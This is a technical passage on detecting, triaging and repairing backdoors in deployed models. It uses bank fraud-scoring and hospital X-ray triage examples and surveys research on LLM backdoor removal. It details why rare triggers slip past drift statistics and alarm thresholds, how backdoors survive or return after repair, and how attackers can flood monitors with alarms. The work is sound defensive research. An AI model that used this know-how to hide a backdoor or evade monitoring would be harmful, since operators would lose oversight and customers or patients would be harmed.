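The bank and the hospital can record a model's inputs, its outputs and, eventually, whether its answers were right, even where a monitor can't read the model's activations. Most routine monitoring uses these records. Almeida, in an engineering guide for the digital bank Nubank, recommends at least charting each input feature and the resulting decisions over time. Organisations may also compare error rates between groups of customers or patients, and check past answers against later outcomes.

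### Shifts in inputs and scores

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to measure how far a feature or score has shifted. The bank divides the scores into $k$ bands and records the share of payments $q_j$ in each band when it approves the model. If the share is later $P_j$, the index is

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(P_j-q_j)\ln\frac{P_j}{q_j}$$

The population stability index (PSI) is zero if no category's share has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a common rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI of 0.25 or more means a substantial change.

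Suppose the bank uses ten bands with 100,000 payments in each. Without the backdoor, the ten daily thefts would fall in the riskiest band. The backdoor moves them to the safest, which now has 100,010 payments while the riskiest has 99,990:

$$\text{PSI}=0.00001\,\ln\frac{0.10001}{0.1}-0.00001\,\ln\frac{0.09999}{0.1}\approx 2\times10^{-9}$$

This is one fifty-millionth of 0.1. About 65,000 payments a day would have to move between those two bands to reach 0.1.

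Lowering the threshold would not help. Even if the customers had not changed, random variation in a million payments would give an average PSI of about $9\times10^{-6}$, which is 4,500 times the effect of the thefts. Real customers also behave differently at weekends and before holidays. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that a sensitive test can easily flag trivial changes in large samples. With 100,000 customers, a standard test rejects stability when the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%.

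Alerts on decisions have the same problem. Almeida gives the example of an alert that goes off when the rate of denied card purchases over six hours falls more than 20% below the previous week's. If the bank normally stops 5,000 payments a day, a backdoor that lets ten thefts through lowers that number by 0.2%, too little to trigger the alert.

### Adding up small changes

The PSI compares one period with a baseline, so a small change that lasts for weeks may never trigger an alarm. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart carries small changes forward from day to day, much as STAR does from token to token. Let $m_i$ be the measurement on day $i$, $\mu$ its normal mean and $k$ an allowance for ordinary variation. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, use one sum for increases and one for decreases. With both sums counted upwards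 from zero, they are

$$U_i=\max\{0,\;m_i-(\mu+k)+U_{i-1}\}$$

$$D_i=\max\{0,\;(\mu-k)-m_i+D_{i-1}\}$$

The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a threshold $h$. Kundu and colleagues set $h$ to four standard deviations of the measurement. According to Bourazas's lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best allowance for detecting a shift of a given size is half that size.

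Suppose the hospital's model normally marks 80 of its 400 daily X-rays as urgent, with a standard deviation of 8. The hospital sets $k$ to 4 and $h$ to 32. Then a new scanner happens to print a mark like the trigger on a tenth of all X-rays. The model sends about eight urgent X-rays a day to the back of the queue, so its daily urgent count falls to about 72. The sum for decreases, $D_i$, grows by about 4 a day and sets off the alarm in eight or nine days. With these settings, false alarms would occur about once every 170 days.

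An attacker who marks one urgent film a week is much harder to notice. The average daily count falls by only 0.14, far less than the allowance. Even with no allowance, the hospital would need more than 75 years of daily counts for such a small shift to reach three standard errors.

Published tests look for much larger changes. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tracked how often a mammography model gave a negative result. When this rate shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, their chart took five days on average to detect it, with about 293 days between false alarms. The method can use the model's outputs alone, without waiting for diagnoses.

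In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on stored chest X-rays and two commercial AI products. They used charts that adjusted for each patient's age and sex to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a given finding. A backdoor triggered by one X-ray a week would lower those odds by far less than half.

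### When drift statistics would work

Drift statistics can detect a backdoor if the trigger is common, as in the scanner example, and poisoning without a trigger if it affects enough inputs. Suppose poisoned data make the fraud scorer underestimate the risk of payments from a region with 20,000 payments a day, and 1,300 of those payments move from the riskiest band to the safest. The PSI for the whole bank is only about 0.00003, but the PSI for the region alone reaches 0.1.

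This works only if the baseline comes from before the poisoning. If the bank sets a new baseline using the poisoned model's scores, the index stays near zero because nothing has changed since. The bank would then have to compare the region's scores with those of an earlier model, or wait for its fraud losses to rise.

Monitoring subgroups also leaves fewer cases in each group. One of Kundu and colleagues' datasets has over 217,000 mammograms, but only 19 positive ones from one type of scanner. One more missed cancer would lower the measured sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) for that scanner by more than five percentage points. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that detecting drift depends heavily on sample size.

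A very narrow count could detect even the ten thefts. Suppose honest customers make 20 payments a day with the trigger's merchant category and pennies, and the thefts raise the count to 30. The standard deviation is about 4.5, so a CUSUM chart with an allowance of 5 and a threshold of 18 would usually raise an alarm within four or five days. But the bank would need a separate chart for each of the 50,000 combinations of category and pennies. A few charts would raise false alarms by chance every day, and sales and price changes would probably cause many more. The bank would also have to guess that it should count these two features together.

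A thief who closely imitates honest customers may leave no measurable change. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial drift to a dataset of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of monitors that did not use outcomes detected every change that affected the inputs, but none that changed which payments were fraudulent while the inputs looked the same.

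### How late the outcomes are

Outcomes can reveal errors that leave the statistics unchanged, but they take time to arrive. If the bank confirms each fraud after exactly 60 days, 600 triggered payments will have gone through before it can label the first one as fraud.

In practice, delays vary widely. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that issuers blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. If the ten thefts used different cards, the bank might know about three of them by the next day. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud based on Brazilian central bank statistics, divides reports into a smaller group with a median delay of 20 minutes and a larger group with a median of five days.

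A complete count takes much longer. For payments made in April 2026, *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) reports that 95% of the fraud reports and chargebacks received by late October had arrived by day 99, and 99% by day 148. Cardholders generally have up to 120 days to dispute a payment, and up to 540 days in some Visa and Mastercard cases, according to Adyen's *Dispute timeframes*.

In a hospital, the delay depends on what counts as an outcome. A radiologist's report may contradict the triage model within a day or two, but a diagnosis usually takes longer. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) followed patients at five NHS trusts in England, of whom 558 had lung cancer. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist reported an abnormality, 50 days when only the AI reported the X-ray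 as normal, and 177 days when both reported it as normal. An older study in Leeds, *Chest X-ray sensitivity and lung cancer outcomes*, found a similar delay of 204 days after a negative X-ray.

Checking the AI against radiologists' reports is faster, but the two often differ for ordinary reasons. In Woznitza and colleagues' trial, they differed on 30.3% of X-rays. At that rate the hospital would have about 120 differences a day, so one caused by a trigger would be easy to miss. Readers may also come to trust the AI too much. In Luis and colleagues' study, readers at one of the two sites accepted the AI's findings more often as the sessions went on. If radiologists agree with the model out of habit, its errors won't show up as differences.

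Some errors are never labeled. If a thief steals from an account opened in a false name, there may be no customer to complain. The bank also can't observe whether a payment it blocked would have been disputed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay in labels only makes the measured error rate out of date, but the rate becomes biased if the model's decisions affect which labels arrive.

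One remedy is to have people investigate a random sample of payments. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that records with missing recent outcomes cannot alone put a limit on the current error rate, because they are consistent with every recent decision being right or every one being wrong. Deng's method therefore relies on random audits and an assumed limit on how fast the error rate can change. In simulations on three financial datasets, it allowed the model to decide 67% to 84% of cases automatically, while people reviewed 24% to 46% of cases, including audits.

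Random audits can measure an average error rate, but they find rare triggers slowly. If the bank audited 1% of its payments, analysts would have to investigate 10,000 a day and would see one triggered payment every ten days on average.

### Searching confirmed errors for a pattern

A trigger that is rare among all payments may be common among the model's mistakes. *PixSim* uses a rate of 56 confirmed frauds per million instant payments. Suppose the bank's model misses 56 other frauds a day besides the ten triggered thefts. The trigger's combination of category and pennies appears in 15% of the 66 missed frauds. If honest customers make 20 payments a day with the same combination, it appears in only 0.003% of all payments.

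The bank can search for such patterns by computing a ratio for each feature value or combination $v$:

$$\text{lift}(v)=\frac{\text{share of missed frauds with }v}{\text{share of all payments with }v}$$

For the trigger, the lift is about 5,000. The search could start before all the labels arrive, because even three missed frauds with the same combination would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the other missed frauds were spread evenly over the 50,000 combinations. If the bank learned of thefts as quickly as the card-blocking figures suggest, a daily search might find the pattern within a few days.

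Frauds also cluster without a backdoor, because thieves reuse methods that work, so a high lift only helps investigators decide where to look. A trigger that involves several features is harder to find, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly and more of them will look unusual by chance. In the hospital case, the bright mark is not a field in the patient's record, so someone would have to compare the images, perhaps starting with films that the radiologist classified as urgent and the model did not.

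*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a related search for merchants where a weak signal shared by known fraudsters is unusually common. Raising the threshold cut the number of suspicious merchants from 84 to 7 without losing any of the known fraudsters the search had caught. When the researchers later checked 20 flagged accounts, the platform had deactivated all of them. Many had no fraud label yet when the search flagged them, so late labels can make a search look less precise than it is.

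### Replays and tests with known answers

A bank that suspects a pattern can replay its logged payments through an earlier version of its model. If the earlier version gives the ten thefts high fraud scores and the current one gives them low scores, the latest retraining probably introduced the problem. The replay uses the attacker's actual payments, so the bank doesn't need to guess the trigger, as it does when it searches artificial combinations before release.

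The bank could also replay all its traffic through the old model each day, without waiting for outcomes. Solozobov notes that large payment processors commonly run a new model alongside the existing one before switching over, and the bank could keep the old model running after the switch. Comparing the two would turn up many harmless disagreements, since retraining is meant to change some answers.

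Replaying requires the exact inputs the model received, the old model, and the code that prepared its inputs. The organisation should keep these for longer than the outcomes take to arrive. Luis and colleagues lost the input and output data from one of their two sites because their monitoring platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they extracted it too late.

The hospital probably can't obtain the vendor's earlier model, but it could compare the product with others. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that uses a group of models to monitor an AI tool for detecting bleeding in the brain.

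Many organisations can also run periodic tests with known answers. For example, the hospital could send the same 50 X-rays through the product every night and check that the results had not changed. This would reveal a faulty update, a damaged file or a mistake in how the system prepares images. But the test would miss the backdoor, however often the hospital ran it, because none of the X-rays would carry the mark that activates it.

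Such tests become much more useful once someone suspects a particular trigger. The hospital could copy the bright mark onto 50 X-rays that the product has correctly flagged as urgent, then submit them again as test cases. If nearly all of them went to the back of the queue, the mark would be the obvious cause. The hospital needs only black-box access for this, but it must keep the altered X-rays out of patients' records.

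### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

Statisticians distinguish random variation from variation with a specific cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* explains that control charts such as CUSUM should raise an alarm only for the second kind, and that the hospital then has to investigate the cause. The chart cannot show whether that cause is a new scanner, a different mix of patients or an attacker.

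The pattern of errors can help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary change in the data. A new scanner would probably affect many kinds of films, and the errors would start when the hospital installed it. A backdoor should affect only inputs with the trigger, and the errors may start long after any change to the model. Neither clue is conclusive, since a backdoor with a broad trigger could affect many cases and a change in one shop's pricing could affect very few.

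A more direct test is to change only the suspected trigger. Suppose the bank adds one penny to the amount of each of the ten thefts and scores them again. If their scores jump from 0.02 to 0.9, the model was relying on the amount ending in .37, which has no obvious connection with fraud. For comparison, the bank should make the same change to payments from other merchants. Ordinary drift would rarely produce such an abrupt, specific effect.

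Even this test can't prove that someone planted the behaviour. A model can learn a shortcut by accident if, for example, a popular subscription costs 9.37 and hardly anyone disputes the charge. A thief who discovered the shortcut could use it just like a backdoor. To find out whether it was deliberate, the bank would have to examine who made the payments in the training data and when. The bank can stop relying on the model for payments of this kind without settling that question first.

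### How retraining can absorb poison

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent data. Almeida recommends frequent, preferably automated, retraining so that the model can learn from the attacks it missed. Retraining may weaken a backdoor if the bank has correctly labelled the thefts, because the model then learns from examples of fraudulent payments that contain the trigger.

Late labels can strengthen a backdoor when the bank retrains its model. Suppose the bank uses the past 60 days of payments and treats every undisputed payment as legitimate. If disputes take 60 days to arrive, about 600 triggered thefts enter the training data labeled as legitimate. Each one could strengthen the new model's association between the trigger and honest payments.

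The bank can reduce this risk by leaving out payments too recent for most disputes to have arrived. Based on *TRIDENT-Seq*'s figures, 95% of the known fraud labels would arrive within 99 days, but waiting that long would mean the model learned about new kinds of fraud more than three months late. Waiting also doesn't help with the attacker's small, genuine purchases, because their labels are already correct.

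Retraining can also hide the evidence if the bank replaces its reference data at the same time. A PSI baseline taken from the new model's scores would already include the effects of the poison, and a replay through last month's model would show no difference if that model already had the backdoor. The bank should therefore keep a model and baseline from before the suspect data entered training, even when they no longer fit its current customers well.

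## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to an alarm

After choosing a monitor, a bank or hospital has to set the monitor's threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. The right threshold depends on how rare triggered inputs are in real use, which a detector's published accuracy does not measure, and on what the organisation can do in response to an alarm.

### How many alarms are real

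Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are triggered, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. Of all inputs, a share $d\pi$ is triggered and sets off an alarm, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ is clean and sets one off anyway. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{triggered}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

At the bank, $\pi$ is 10 in 1,000,000. Suppose its monitor has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 15%, close to the better results for Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting on language models. It would flag 9.9 triggered payments a day and about 150,000 clean ones, so about one alarm in 15,000 would be real. If each alarm took an analyst ten minutes, the bank would need more than 3,000 analysts. If the false-positive rate were 0.01%, the monitor would raise 100 false alarms a day, about one alarm in eleven would be real,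 and three analysts could handle them all.

The same rule in the form of odds shows which of the two rates matters more:

$$\frac{P(\text{triggered}\mid\text{alarm})}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{d}{f}$$

Before an alarm, the odds that a payment is triggered are 1 to 99,999. An alarm multiplies these odds by $d/f$, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. This factor is 6.6 for the monitor with a 15% false-positive rate, and raising that monitor's detection rate from 99% to 100% would increase it only to 6.7. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001%.

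The bank can lower any monitor's false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but the monitor then misses more attacks. Suppose the scores of clean and triggered payments follow two bell curves of equal width. If a threshold catches 99% of triggered payments and flags 15% of clean ones, the averages of the two curves are about 3.4 standard deviations apart. Raising the threshold until only 0.01% of clean payments exceed it cuts the detection rate to about 36%. The monitor then catches three or four of the ten thefts, and about one alarm in 29 is real.

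The stricter setting is still better. If each theft costs the bank $2,000, the average alarm is worth 13 cents at the loose setting and about $70 at the strict one. Ten minutes of an analyst's time probably costs between those amounts.

At the hospital, a 15% false-positive rate means 60 false alarms a day. Radiologists read all 400 films anyway, so the flags add little reading, but each flagged film loses its place in the triage order. If 80 of the 400 films are urgent, false alarms would remove about 12 urgent films a day from their place in that order. With one triggered film a week, there would be 420 false alarms for each real one.

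### How many clean cases it takes to show a low rate

A false-positive rate of 0.01% is hard to establish because it takes a large number of clean cases. If the true rate is $f$, the chance that $n$ independent clean cases raise no alarm is $(1-f)^n$. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero alarms, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad f\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

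To show that the rate is at most 0.01%, the bank therefore needs about 30,000 clean cases with no alarms. One alarm raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the bank would then need 47,000 cases. The test is strict, because a monitor whose true rate was exactly 0.01% would average three alarms in 30,000 cases and would pass only 5% of the time.

A calibration set of 200 is far too small here, although it is enough for Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting to set a threshold at a 10% false-alarm rate. Even if 200 new clean cases raised no alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms a day at the bank. If the threshold were set at the highest of the 200 calibration scores, the next clean payment would have a one in 201 chance of exceeding it, which means about 5,000 false alarms a day.

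The bank sees 30,000 payments in 43 minutes, but a sample from one Tuesday morning would include no weekend shopping and few night-time transfers, so the bank should draw its sample at random from several weeks of payments. The hospital needs 75 days to collect 30,000 films, and by then someone may have replaced the scanner or updated the model. The formula also assumes that the payments or films are independent, so 30,000 payments from 300 regular customers would contain much less information than 30,000 independent ones.

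Once the monitor is running, the number of alarms measures the false-positive rate, because nearly all of them are false. If false alarms average 100 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 10. A jump to 200 means something has changed, perhaps customers' habits or the way another system prepares the data. The ten thefts would raise the count by only about one standard deviation, so the bank can't detect them that way.

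### Two tests in a row

A monitor accurate enough for the bank may take too much computation to run on a million payments. Keenan and colleagues suggest two-stage monitoring for their own slow method. It runs the slower test only on inputs that a faster test flags, and raises an alarm only if both tests flag the input.

Suppose the fast test catches 99% of triggered payments and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones. The slow test takes one second of processor time, catches 95% of triggered payments and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones.

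| Arrangement | Thefts caught a day | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real | Processor time for the costly test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap test alone | 9.9 | 150,000 | 1 in 15,000 | None |
| Costly test on every payment | 9.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 106 | 278 hours |
| Both, with independent errors | 9.4 | 150 | 1 in 17 | 42 hours |
| Both, with the greatest possible overlap in false alarms | 9.4 | 1,000 | 1 in 107 | 42 hours |

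If the two tests err independently on clean payments, their false-positive rates multiply, giving a combined rate of 15% × 0.1% = 0.015%. But some clean payments, such as a customer's first purchase abroad, may trigger both tests. In the worst case, the 150,000 clean payments flagged by the fast test include all 1,000 that the slow test would wrongly flag. The fast test then saves 236 hours of computation but does not reduce the number of false alarms.

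The bank can measure this overlap without any triggered payments by running the more resource-intensive test on a sample of clean payments that the lighter test has flagged. It then compares how often that test raises an alarm on these payments with how often it does so on clean payments in general.

Two detectors that both read activations are probably a poor pair, because such detectors gave closely matching results in Johnston and colleagues' experiments. A test that uses different evidence is more likely to make different mistakes. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, report that a filter on the model's output stopped 144 of 145 malicious outputs without a false alarm. When the attacker disguised the commands in six ways, searching for the structure of a dangerous command caught all six, while fixed patterns caught four. The filter works on program code and commands, so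 it could not detect a persuasive but fraudulent message, and Fu and Gao did not test it on an agent doing real work.

Requiring both tests to flag an input also lets an attacker escape by evading just one of them. The hospital might prefer an alarm whenever either test flags a film. If two tests each catch 80% of triggered films and wrongly flag 1% of clean ones, together they would catch 96%, assuming their misses are independent, with about eight false alarms a day. The same rule at the bank would produce nearly 20,000 false alarms a day.

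### How long a check can take

A check can prevent harm only if it finishes before the decision takes effect or while someone can still reverse the decision. In the first case, if the check takes $t_c$, the fallback takes $t_f$ and the decision takes effect after $T$, the system needs

$$t_c+t_f\le T$$

Suppose the bank has 300 milliseconds to answer a card terminal, and the fraud scorer and the network use 200 of them. A 20-millisecond test fits in the remaining time if the fallback is a simple rule, but a one-second test does not. To use the longer test, the bank can make shoppers with flagged payments wait, which at a 15% false-positive rate means 150,000 people a day. It can also approve the payment, finish the test in the background and try to recover the money if the test confirms the alarm.

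The fast test's slowest runs matter more than its average time. If it averages 20 milliseconds but takes more than 100 on one payment in 200, it won't finish in time for 5,000 payments a day. The bank has to decide in advance whether to approve those payments unchecked or send them to the fallback. Approving them unchecked gives an attacker a reason to look for inputs that slow the test down. Traffic peaks cause a similar problem. The 150,000 payments flagged each day average 1.7 a second, but at five times the usual traffic the slower test would need about nine processors.

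Making a decision easier to reverse is sometimes simpler than making the monitor faster. A coding agent that works on a copy of the project can delete every file without lasting damage, because nobody replaces the original until the check is complete. The hospital has more time to reverse a decision. If it moves an X-ray film back to the front of the queue after five minutes, the delay does the patient almost no harm, but after a week the move may no longer help.

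### From the alarm to a confirmed trigger

Many organisations have no settled procedure for responding to an alarm. Rao, Keller and colleagues collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026). One practitioner said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others asked whether it would be possible to backtrack after harm.

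The urgent step is to withhold the output, which for an agent means not running the command. A language model that displays its answer word by word needs either a check that finishes before the first word appears or a short delay in showing the text.

The **fallback** then takes over, and it must not produce the result the attacker wants. If the bank approves any payment it has no time to check, an alarm won't stop a triggered payment. Declining all flagged payments protects against the thief but annoys 100 honest customers a day at the strict setting, so sending them to analysts is probably best. If the hospital moved every flagged film to the front of the queue, it would protect a patient whose film carries the mark, but at a 15% false-positive rate it would also put about 48 routine films ahead of urgent ones each day. An earlier version of the model is a risky fallback until someone has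 shown that it doesn't have the same backdoor.

Next, someone has to **preserve the evidence** before a restart or an automatic update destroys it. The record should contain the exact input, both as it arrived and as the model received it, along with the output, the hash of the model file, the configuration, and the monitor's score and threshold at the time. For a language model, it should also include the documents the model retrieved and the settings for random choices, since the same prompt may otherwise give a different answer. This record often contains personal data, so the organisation should restrict who can read it.

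An analyst can then **replay the case** on an isolated copy of the model to look for the trigger. The alarm identifies only the payment, which may have 50 features. The analyst can replace one feature at a time with a common value and score the payment again, because a trigger that requires a combination stops working when any part is missing. In the fraud example, the score would jump when the merchant category changed and again when the pennies changed. Fifty runs would reveal both parts of the trigger, whereas testing every pair would take 1,225. The hospital can similarly cover one small square of the film at a time. With a 20-by-20 grid, this takes 400 runs and needs only black-box access, but it works only if the model would rate the film urgent without the mark.

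The chance that an alarm is real after passing the replay test depends on how likely it was to be real beforehand. Suppose 90% of real triggers and 1% of false alarms would pass. An alarm that passes then has about a 90% chance of being real if one alarm in eleven is real, but only a 0.6% chance if one in 15,000 is. In the second case, the bank would need further evidence, such as a customer's report that the payment was a theft.

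Once the bank has confirmed the trigger, it can search its past logs for it. In the earlier example, 20 honest payments and ten thefts a day had the same combination, so 60 days of logs would contain about 1,800 matches, 600 of them thefts. The search may also show that the attack began long before the first alarm. It should also cover the training data and any other model trained on that data.

Knowing the trigger also lets the bank contain the problem without stopping the model. It can send the 30 matching payments a day to analysts and let the model handle the rest. If the analysts are sure only about the merchant category, they will have to review all the payments in that category, an average of 2,000 a day if there are 500 categories.

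To roll back, the bank runs the confirmed thefts through saved versions of the model and selects the most recent version that gives them high fraud scores. The bank also has to restore the input code and monitor calibration that go with that version, which will be worse at recognising recent kinds of fraud. If every saved version contains the backdoor, the bank has to keep sending matching payments to analysts until it has repaired the model.

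### Repairing the model

Training the model further on clean data, the obvious repair, often fails to remove a backdoor. When Khilar tried it on small language models, the attack success rate stayed at 99%. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They conclude that the changes LoRA makes when trained on clean data are too weak to remove a backdoor already in the original weights.

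More targeted methods appeared during 2026. In November, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be mined"; Antipov, 2026) reported on three that disable a backdoor before anyone uses its trigger. They differ in when the defender can apply them and what the defender needs to use them.

One method adds several specialised blocks to a model during fine-tuning on data that may be poisoned, and trains the model so that the malicious behaviour collects in one of them. Setting a single control value to zero then disconnects that block. Antipov reports tests on four model families, three attacks and two tasks. In most of them, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%. This could help a bank that has to train on data it doesn't fully trust, but not one whose model is already finished.

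Another method repairs a finished model when nobody knows the trigger and no clean version exists. It comes from Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, and has four steps:

1. Make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different known backdoor in each, for instance an insult that follows the word "PurpleWolf".
2. Train a matching copy for each one on the same clean examples but without the poisoned ones.
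3. Subtract the weights of each clean copy from those of its backdoored partner, $\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{bd}}-\theta_i^{\text{clean}}$, and look for the components that change in every pair.
4. Remove or reset those components in the suspect model, then fine-tune it briefly to restore its fluency.

The subtraction cancels whatever was already in the suspect model, so the original backdoor does not distort the comparison. Li and Kim report that the method removed backdoors that made models express a chosen sentiment, refuse requests or insert code. A repair has to reach so many parts of the model because, in their preparatory experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the backdoor survived unless they removed the poisoned changes from at least 12 consecutive blocks of its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Removing the changes from the attention layers alone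 did not stop it.

The remaining method, also by Li and Kim, repairs a LoRA adapter. It treats the backdoor as a small number of directions in the adapter's weights and removes them. Antipov reports that this reduced the attack success rate from almost 100% to under 10% without retraining.

Fu and Gao built a simpler version of this idea. In each layer that the adapter changes, the output for an input $x$ is $Wx+\beta BAx$, where $W$ holds the original weights, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's two small matrices, and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. They run 12 ordinary instructions with and without an added phrase and record how the phrase changes the adapter's contribution. If $u$ is the main direction of these changes, with length 1, they replace $B$ with

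$$B'=(I-uu^\top)B$$

The adapter can then no longer push the layer's output in that direction. Fu and Gao did not need the real trigger for this repair, because polite endings such as ", thank you" gave a very similar direction. $B$ amplifies one direction more than the others whatever the phrase. The repair took less than five seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero on their standard test.

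Removing a single direction worked less well when the backdoor was spread over several. With a trigger based on double negatives, the attack still succeeded 54.2% of the time after one direction was removed, and lowering that rate required removing six. On one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, the success rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%.

#### Whether the backdoor comes back

A backdoor can remain even when the attack success rate is zero. Fu and Gao trained their repaired adapters on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the backdoor worked again 100% of the time, and 91.7% to 97.2% of the time with their reproduction of Li and Kim's adapter method. The repair had changed $B$ but left $A$ able to respond to the trigger, so a little training reconnected the two.

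A second pass over the same five examples planted the backdoor even in a clean base model, so only the result after one pass shows that some trace of the backdoor had survived. Real retraining would mix the poisoned examples with many clean ones, which should slow the backdoor's recovery. But an attacker who can influence the next training set may well supply more than five poisoned examples.

Fu and Gao propose using directions from a clean adapter to fill the space that the repair leaves. The backdoor then stayed at zero after one pass and reached 43% after two, but for the double-negative trigger the figure after two passes was still 100%. The method also requires a suitable clean adapter.

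#### Using a known trigger

A successful replay makes further repairs possible. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes that the defender has the weights and the trigger, and so can create as many triggered prompts as needed. Its method edits the weights so that the model answers these prompts as if the trigger were absent. Fu and Gao found that one training pass over their five poisoned examples undid this repair too.

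Khilar took the trigger word that the weight scan had identified and removed its direction from the first six layers. On 17 backdoored models, this reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, and 14 of the models met all the targets for security, accuracy and fluency. When Khilar removed the top three candidates instead of one, in case the first was wrong, six models met them.

Operators can also adjust a model's activations while it runs, which is easier to undo than changing its weights. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. A correction built from the questions in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe worked no better than random corrections, but one built from the actual trigger did better. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage such corrections do to a model's written answers.

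Other researchers remove an unknown backdoor by planting one that they control. The method in *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) plants known backdoors in the suspect model, which draws the internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors together. Further training then restores normal answers for both. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes 115 experiments with a similar procedure on agents. Planting a harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and training the model to forget the harmless backdoor removed almost all the rest. In agents with up to four backdoors, removing one that the defender knew about also removed 52 of 60 others. Because eight remained, the bank should test a repaired agent as carefully as a new one.

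#### What a repair costs when the alarm was false

Most alarms are false, so a bank may repair a clean model. Fu and Gao applied their repair method to a clean adapter that had learned to answer briefly. The average length of its answers grew from 56 to 119 characters, close to the 141 of the model without the adapter. They advise checking for a backdoor before any repair. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment, which would serve as this check.

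Some repairs seem to do less harm to a model's normal performance. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports that its method preserved the performance of clean models because it removes only what resembles a set of known backdoors. The repair in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) cut attack success from 100% to 0% in one test and 1.56% in another. The score for the quality of image captions fell by less than one point out of about 124.

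A single measurement of how much a repair reduces a model's performance may be misleading. *TARE* (2026) tested a repair that blends the backdoored weights with the original ones and then fine-tunes the result on 2,000 clean examples. The repair removed the backdoor with each of three different sets of examples, but measured performance fell by 8.60 points with one set and rose by 0.45 and 0.70 points with the other two. Results varied similarly for a model that had never contained a backdoor. A bank should therefore repeat the repair with different clean data, and ideally try it on a clean model too, before deciding how much the repair reduces performance.

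All these repairs are for language models or models that combine language and images. A fraud scorer built from decision trees is much faster to train, so the bank would normally retrain it from scratch with correct labels and without the attacker's purchases. The hospital has to wait for its vendor. Like any other update, the repaired model needs a new hash, scan and monitor calibration. The bank should also replay the payments confirmed to carry the trigger, both on the repaired model and after each later update, since further training may revive the backdoor.

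### Telling others

The provider needs to know about a confirmed backdoor, as do other organisations that use the same checkpoint or dataset. Customers or patients may have suffered losses, and some laws set reporting deadlines that can pass before the investigation ends. A useful notice includes the file's hash, the dates and the evidence. At first, it is best to share the trigger only with those who can act on it, because anyone who learns it can use it against organisations that have not yet switched models.

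It is not always clear where to send such a notice. Some practitioners in Rao and colleagues' study did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channels as an ordinary security flaw. Public databases of AI incidents each use their own criteria. Logs that would help other victims may contain personal data that the organisation cannot legally share without consent.

### Stopping too much, and alarms that someone provokes

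Switching off the whole model can do more harm than the backdoor. If the bank's model stops 5,000 payments a day, and even if only a tenth of them are thefts, switching it off would let through up to 500 thefts a day to prevent ten. At the hospital, shutting down the triage product would take priority away from 80 urgent films a day because of one marked film a week. It is therefore usually better to send only suspicious cases to the fallback. Shutting the model down completely makes sense if it controls irreversible actions, or if investigators cannot tell which inputs are affected.

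An attacker may also set off alarms deliberately. Someone who makes many small payments can learn which ones the monitor flags, because those take longer or lead to a phone call. If that person then sends 1,000 clean but odd payments a day, the share of alarms that are real drops from one in eleven to about one in 112, and handling the alarms would take 23 analysts instead of three. The bank might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more triggered payments through. If the fallback is to pass flagged payments under $50 automatically to save analysts' time, the attacker could also provoke alarms to avoid the fraud model.

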